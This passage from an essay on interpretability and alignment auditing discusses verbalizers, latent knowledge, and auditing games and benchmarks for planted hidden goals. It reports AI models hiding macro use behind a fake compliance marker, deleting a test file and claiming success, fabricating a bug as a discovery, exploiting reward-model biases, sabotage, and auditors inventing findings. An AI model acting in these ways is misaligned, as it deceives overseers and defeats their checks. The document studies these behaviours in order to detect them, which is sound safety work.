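The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games expressed it better than the same number of patterns from human games, however many were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. At these rates, about 17 of 1,000 candidates would pass both. Because the second filter only compares the two sets of games, a "new" concept may still be one that some person has thought of.

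The researchers could not name the concepts, so they taught them with examples, as chess coaches do. Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before | Matched it afterwards |
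|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who learned from random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison for the network. The players may have improved because they picked up AlphaZero's general style, or because the second set of puzzles was easier.

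In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would be tempted to chase it away with a pawn, then retreated to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the idea clever, and solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

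Players already knew the trick of provoking a pawn, but AlphaZero seemed to use it in a new way. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn rules about what matters in a position, such as getting the king to safety early, and that AlphaZero has no such habits. This would be a mild concept misfit, since the concept combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way and the grandmaster could discuss it in ordinary chess terms.

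The lessons did not always work. For a concept about valuing space over material, one player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so they may have understood more than their scores show.

People can therefore learn at least some concepts for which they have no word. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so their success is weak evidence about the thousands of directions that such a filter would discard, some of which might be impossible to explain.

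### Coining a word

A dozen puzzles can be enough for a grandmaster, who already knows a great deal about chess, to grasp a concept that has no name. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) propose inventing words that people and models can share, much as people coined "doomscrolling" when they needed it.

A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it reads. Hewitt and colleagues added a new token to Google's small model Gemma-3-4B and initially gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then trained only that embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request to "give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, one reply that showed the concept and one ordinary reply. Training adjusted the embedding to make the first reply more likely and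 to favour it over the second.

They tested seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and replies one sentence long, and measured how far the new word moved the model towards the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the new word − ordinary score) / (training examples' score − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, shortening replies to about two sentences. The average across the seven concepts was 92%. The word for long answers closed the least of its gap, at 36%.

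Knowing that a new word works does not reveal what it means, so Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma. It said the word for wrong answers meant replies with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although its training had included no descriptions. To check such reports, the researchers replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured the effect again. A second model compiled descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and these closed 83% of the gap on average.

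Single-word synonyms did much worse, closing 39% of the gap even with the best one for each concept. One surprising synonym was "lack", which Gemma listed when asked for synonyms of a word for one-sentence replies. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. It also cut the median reply of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym, because it works on models but would puzzle a person.

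Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect a word's initial embedding rather than the effect the word acquired in training. The word for replies that often use "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. Without the replacement test, a researcher might have taken these words as evidence of a strange machine concept.

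People have no word for replies that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference reply. In one experiment, Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time when the prompt used a word coined for them, and 28% of the time when it gave five examples instead. People can use the coined word to ask for these replies without being able to recognise one, so it lets them control the concept without grasping it.

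In all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept and supplied the examples. To name one of the model's own concepts, they would first have to find it and collect examples, as Schut and colleagues did for chess.

### Turning activations into sentences

The J-lens can find states that nobody chose in advance, but it can only list existing tokens. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activation in place of a word's embedding and describes the activation in whole sentences. Training one is difficult because, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* points out, nobody knows what an activation encodes.

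Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by adding a second model, the reconstructor, which sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation, training reduces the average of:

‖h − R(z)‖²

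The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. Without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this stage, the rebuilt activations account for 30–40% of the variance in the originals. In the main training, the reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to h, while the verbalizer generates descriptions and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to smaller errors more likely. The rebuilt activations then account for 60–80% of the variance.

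If an activation can be reconstructed from its description, the description contains information about the activation. The reconstructor might still interpret the description differently from a person, because the two models could develop a private code. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final versions for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the exact wording probably carries little hidden information.

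The descriptions still contain many false statements. When a text is about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that don't. Deleting a true claim usually harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

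Editing a description can show whether it captures something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete the couplet about the carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt activations from both versions and steered Claude with the difference between them. The steering worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

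A second edit is more informative because the new word was not one Claude would write in its answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the standing instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered Claude with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random pattern. However, Claude's original tendency to give even numbers is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

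Anthropic used a verbalizer on Claude Mythos Preview during training. In one case, the model was told to complete a task without macros (small automated scripts). It used them anyway and added a line with no effect, "No_macro_used=True", to the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about being graded, but the verbalizer's output described the line as a "compliance marker" and a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anthropic did not test whether any such reasoning caused the model to add the line.

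In another case, the model deleted a test file and reported success. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens. Sparse-autoencoder features suggested that the model represented the deletion as breaking a rule, but none indicated a grader. Either the model represented a grader in a way the features didn't capture, or the verbalizer added the grader to its descriptions.

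The blog Astral Codex Ten objects that a verbalizer is itself a black box, and that an auditor who suspects a model of plotting is asking a copy of that model for the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that training rewards the verbalizer for putting as much of the activation as possible into words, so it may report honestly even if the original model would not. They are less confident about information that a model cannot put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

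### A translator that reports what people would conclude

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more basic problem. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and its owners use the predictions to protect a diamond. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The model might represent the theft even though the predicted footage looks fine. The owners therefore train a reporter, which reads the model's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

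People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these cases right. A direct translator reports what the model represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that.

| Case | Model represents | Direct translator says | Human simulator says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | There | There | There |
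| Theft in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Picture in front of the camera | Gone | Gone | There |

Training on the first two cases cannot separate the reporters. Adding the third could favour the simulator, because a person who was fooled would label it "there". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same argument about chatbots, that training on correct answers does not favour a model that tells the truth over one that tells its questioners what they believe.

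One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter could use the state to choose randomly among stories that a person would consider possible. Its answers would depend on the state without describing it.

Natural language autoencoders only partly avoid the translator problem. Their main training doesn't directly reward descriptions for matching what a person would conclude. But their first stage trains them to imitate a reader's guesses about a passage, and the main training may not undo this, because a good summary of the passage may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation. The reconstructor began as a copy of the original model, so if a description mentions the camera footage, the reconstructor might infer the theft. The verbalizer would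 then get little extra reward for reporting the theft.

As in the counterexample with the die, a verbalizer could use the choice of story as its code. The tests for private codes would not detect this, because paraphrasing a false story leaves the story intact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the passage harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, so some false claims carry information. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that researchers cannot simply call an implausible description false, because it might still be true of the model's computation.

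The macro example does not help settle the question, because a person who saw "No_macro_used=True" at the top of a script full of macros would also suspect a trick. Better evidence comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with replies in the original language. In one case, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the message gave a reader any plausible reason to think of it, and Claude then replied in Russian. This suggests that the verbalizer was probably translating in this case rather than simulating a reader.

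Coined words avoid the problem in a different way. A person can use the word without a description, and the replacement test checks any description against the model's behaviour, whether or not people find it convincing. "Lack" largely passed this test, though a simulator of human judgement would probably not have suggested it. But people or other models still have to choose the training examples. If they mistakenly labelled some dishonest replies "honest", the new word would come to describe replies that look honest to the labellers.

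In a talk abstract that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argued that solving only the straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about how to describe what the model knows, would go much of the way towards safe deployment. The concepts that Schut and colleagues taught were not straightforward in this way. Their method avoids the translator problem most fully because it uses no translator. AlphaZero supplied the solutions, and nobody had to judge what it represented. A grandmaster's explanation of a move could be wrong, but the next puzzle would test what the grandmaster had learned. However, people need many examples of the model acting on the concept, and an auditor would have none for an aim that the model had not yet acted on.

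## Can an auditor find a hidden goal when the model's concepts are uncertain?

An auditor who is unsure what a model's states represent may still be able to identify its goal. Researchers have tested this by training dozens of models to have secret goals and asking auditors who do not know the goals to find them. The auditors often succeed. It is less clear whether they would do as well with a goal that nobody had planted.

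### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test, which they called an auditing game. It used a weakness in chatbot training. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to write replies that a second network, called a reward model, scores highly. The reward model stands in for human judges, but it has biases that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

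Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a model this goal by training it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then training it to satisfy those biases without telling users. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the supposed biases included a preference for recipes with chocolate and for replies that recommend bottled water, so the model was inclined to add chocolate when a user asked for a banana bread recipe.

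The model also acted on some reward-model biases that appeared in the documents but not in its later training. A model with only a fixed set of bad habits would not have done so. By Churchland's rule, a model that desires a high score and believes that reward models favor chocolate will add chocolate, and it will act the same way on any other bias it learns about. The planted state therefore had some of the functions of a desire.

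Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that had its weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams tested the model's behaviour, searched its training data and examined its features. According to the United Nations University, sparse autoencoders helped by linking the model's odd behaviour to the training documents about reward models.

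Those documents made the teams' task much easier. Once a feature had led a team to them, the team could read about the biases in plain English and did not have to decide whether any internal state was a desire. A goal that arose by accident would probably have no such documents. Later work partly removes the need for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to describe the same model's activations, and AI agents given those descriptions could find the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing the training data.

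Three successes in four attempts say little about how often such audits work. Suppose that every team has the same chance p of success. The chance that at least three of four teams succeed is:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

Suppose each team succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that at least three of the four teams succeed is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.19. The chance that at least one team fails is 1 − p⁴, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.99. A 95% interval for the success rate therefore runs from 19% to 99%, so three successes in four are consistent with a method that usually fails or one that almost never fails.

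One team had much less access than the others, which may be why it failed. But if one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as a bad choice of questions, there was a one in four chance that it would be this team. To learn more, researchers needed to repeat the game many times with new people, since anyone who had played once knew the answer. Anthropic later rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data so that others could test their methods on it.

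### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each game with no prior knowledge. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and one steers conversations toward a hidden goal of making users attached to it. This last goal is close to the aim of keeping users talking.

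The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that showed it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the model from confessing. This gave four models for each behaviour and 56 in all.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold an ordinary conversation with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if a second language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

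| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reading records of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. It accounts for the whole improvement, because the same three tools gave success rates of 34.5–35.0% when the agent wrote the prompts itself. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

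Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped only with some models. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

In one case, an internal tool clearly helped the agent decide what to ask about. A model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and for criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It did better with two of the tools that had helpers, succeeding in 15 runs with each.

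In another case, the autoencoder produced good evidence but the agent failed to use it. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. One active feature stood for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the answer. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model would cheat. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. Checking whether a clue supports a given hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right hypothesis.

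Some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. The "honesty" vector therefore did not reliably produce honest answers.

These results favour the behaviour-first view, since the three best tools relied on the model's text. But the figures measure only how well one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, used each tool. It was a small model even in 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) have already trained the same model to match the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their measures of auditing.

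Rosu and Wang also found that an auditor rewarded for alarming findings learned to manufacture them, and that one rewarded for identifying a planted behaviour learned to announce conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and they had to include models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms rare. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rate there does not penalise an agent that accuses every model of something.

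### Reading a planted goal from the internals

The J-lens lists the words that a model's internal state disposes it to say. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the model from the auditing game just as the model began to reply. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25, both when the model was about to write a recipe and when a user had asked only "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied the J-lens to a version of the model without the planted goal, or when they applied the older logit lens to the model with the planted goal.

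They also studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had then become harmful in ways nobody had trained it to be. On 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers, words like "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens as the model began its reply, but they almost never appeared in a comparison model.

An auditor who saw these words would know what to investigate next, which the agents in AuditBench often did not, but the words are weaker evidence of what the model wants. Reward models are irrelevant to 17 times 23, so a model that pursued its goal efficiently would have no reason to think of them there. The second model's words may partly reflect the documents it was recently trained on. Its first stage of training used documents that described ways of cheating on code, and "trick" and "secretly" already appeared after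 this stage, before the model had practised any cheating.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this is a general effect of training a model on a narrow subject. They compared models' activations on the first few words of random text before and after such training. The differences revealed the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. A planted goal may therefore be unusually easy to find, because the training that planted it leaves traces of its subject in the model's activations, even on unrelated text.

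Other methods use the same comparison. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They tested this on models with several kinds of planted flaws, including hidden triggers and emergent misalignment, and built auditing methods that find the trained behaviour from the weights. Comparing neurons requires no labelled examples, which helps an auditor who does not know what to look for. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores the two models give to possible next words. It detected hidden objectives in difficult cases where an earlier method had failed.

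All of these comparisons need a suitable earlier version of the model. If a developer accidentally adds a harmful goal in a short final stage of training, an auditor inside the company can compare the model with the version from before that stage. No single comparison will isolate a goal that developed gradually over the whole of training.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so auditors count how often its written reasoning, its J-lens words (such as "fake" and "fictional") or a verbalizer's descriptions refer to a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the count from the verbalizer's descriptions fell when they made the test more realistic.

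### Goals that began as English sentences

Every planted goal in these tests began as a description in English. In AuditBench, one language model turned the description into training documents or conversations, and another compared the agent's guesses with it. The benchmark could not include a goal that nobody could describe in English, because both the training data and the grading depended on the description.

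Suppose that a share q of the hidden goals in real models have a good English description. Auditors find these at a rate s and the others at a rate u. The overall rate is then:

qs + (1 − q)u

AuditBench estimates that its agent with the best tool finds 58% of the hidden goals that have a good description (s). It does not estimate what share of hidden goals have one (q), or how often the agent finds those that don't (u). If 90% have a good description, the overall success rate is between 52% and 62%, depending on u. If only half do, it is between 29% and 79%. Even the 58% may be too high for real goals, because Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

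The J-lens is even more restricted because it returns only single tokens. "Reward" and "bias" happen to name the planted goal well, but if a goal had no name, the J-lens would return the nearest available words or nothing that made sense. Gurnee and colleagues add that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not use these reportable states.

### Would a model's own goals be in human terms?

Someone who trusts these audits can reply that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. If later training pushes a model towards a new goal, the easiest change is to strengthen something the model already represents, and most of what it represents came from that writing. If this is right, q is close to 1 and planted goals are a fair sample.

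Several findings support the reply. Shone and Dunlap report that retraining reuses functions that neurons already had in the original model. Emergent misalignment drew on persona directions that existed before any harmful training. In both cases, the new behaviour came from existing, fairly familiar parts of the model.

Some faults that nobody planted are also easy to describe. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a method that makes hidden behaviours more noticeable by retraining a limited part of the model. The method worked on seven AuditBench models, and the researchers also applied it to two unplanted behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to show apparent distress in long conversations, and a Qwen model claims to have run code it cannot run.

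Familiar words also appeared in the J-lens in a case where nothing had been planted. An engineer asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in the core of an operating system. Claude failed, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the J-lens when Claude changed course, and "fake" appeared as Claude wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception.

These cases are a biased sample, however. Researchers noticed the distress and the false claims because people have words for them. They are less likely to notice a tendency with no name, and less likely to write a case study about it if they do. The cases show that some goals and faults of language models fit human terms, but not what share do.

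The evidence on the other side is also indirect. AlphaZero developed strategic ideas that grandmasters had to learn from examples, but it was not trained on human writing, so the reply does not apply to it. The maze-solving network was oddly attracted to cheese just behind a wall, which suggests that training by reward can produce an aim that is close to the obvious description, "get the cheese," but differs from it in ways nobody intended.

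Language models now get a good deal of training by reward, which works whether or not anyone can describe what earns the reward. The coined word for replies that a stronger model would rate as more probable shows that a small language model can follow a standard that people cannot recognise in its output. The researchers chose that standard, so the model did not form the goal by itself. But a real reward model could have a similar bias that no document mentions and that has no plain description like "likes chocolate". A chatbot that learned to satisfy this bias would have nearly the same goal as the model in the auditing game. It would be correct to say "it wants a high score", but an auditor could not use that description to predict what the chatbot would do.

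The evidence as a whole makes it likely that many of a language model's aims are close to something people can describe. The greater danger for an auditor is then a description that is right in the cases they have tried but wrong in others, rather than a goal that no one can describe.

### Testing a suspected goal

An auditor can guard against this by writing down in advance what behavior to expect if the model has the suspected goal, and what to expect under the closest alternative explanations. For example, the model that may be trying to keep its users talking ends most replies with a follow-up question, but this could also be a polite habit. Suppose a user mentions that follow-up questions make them close the window. The model should stop asking if it wants the conversation to last and has understood the remark, but it will probably continue if the questions are a habit. A model that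 wants to please the user will also stop, so the auditor needs a second case to tell these two goals apart, such as a user who wants to finish quickly but is easy to distract.

These tests use Churchland's rule and do not require the auditor to have found a "desire" in the network. They also work if the English description is only approximate. When a prediction fails, the auditor learns where the description differs from the model's aim and can revise the description, much as the researchers revised "get the cheese". An auditor who wrote the prediction down only after seeing the result could make almost any result fit.

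The model's internals can suggest which predictions to test and help explain the results, but no single way of dividing up the network is reliable enough to use alone. For example, a feature for "engagement" may fail to activate because of absorption. The auditor should therefore look for the suspected state among neurons, in autoencoders of several sizes and with a trained probe, and investigate any disagreement between them. If "lonely user" appears in only one list of features, it may be an artifact of that list.

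The auditor then needs to test causally whether the label fits what they found. As the "unsafe and risky code" feature showed, steering at one strength in one direction is not enough. The auditor should also test random directions of the same size, since a strong enough push in any direction may change the reply. If switching the state off changes nothing, the auditor also has to consider self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the loss.

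An auditor has to run the same checks in different settings. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. The auditing agent rarely discovered this through conversation alone, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. On the versions with weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation and the model invented users from Anthropic. The words "trick" and "secretly" likewise appeared only on coding requests. In a later game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, and they generally did so only when Anthropic used them internally. An auditor who tested any of these models in ordinary chats could run thousands of conversations and see nothing wrong.

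### "Not found" and "absent"

When an audit finds nothing, the conclusion depends on how often the same audit finds something that is there. Suppose that half of the models sent for audit have a hidden behaviour like those in AuditBench, and that the auditor never raises a false alarm. A run with the best tool misses the behaviour 42% of the time. After one such run finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour is:

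(0.5 × 0.42) / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.30

The audit has lowered the chance that the model has a hidden goal from 50% to 30%. On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the tools succeeded in an average of only 22.2% of runs, so a run that found nothing would lower the chance from 50% to 44%.

Repeated runs tend to miss the same things, so adding more helps less than one might expect. If a behaviour shows up in 1 conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 conversations from normal use will include it about 95% of the time. But if it appears only with Anthropic's researchers and the auditor never poses as one, running more conversations won't expose it.

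Work on "unlearning" shows how easily people can confuse the two verdicts. Developers sometimes retrain a model to forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test it with questions. Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models retrained this way and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on the test can therefore look like evidence that the knowledge is gone when the model may still have it.

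An auditor who finds no hidden goal should therefore report "not found", and state which settings the audit covered, which tools it used and how often those tools find similar planted goals. Reporting that a goal is "absent" is a much stronger claim. An auditor can come close to supporting that claim for a specific goal that predicts specific behaviour, by showing that the predictions fail in the settings where the goal would matter most. This doesn't work for hidden goals in general, because they include goals that nobody has thought to describe, so there is no list of predictions to test. A success rate on planted goals, however high, can't replace those tests.
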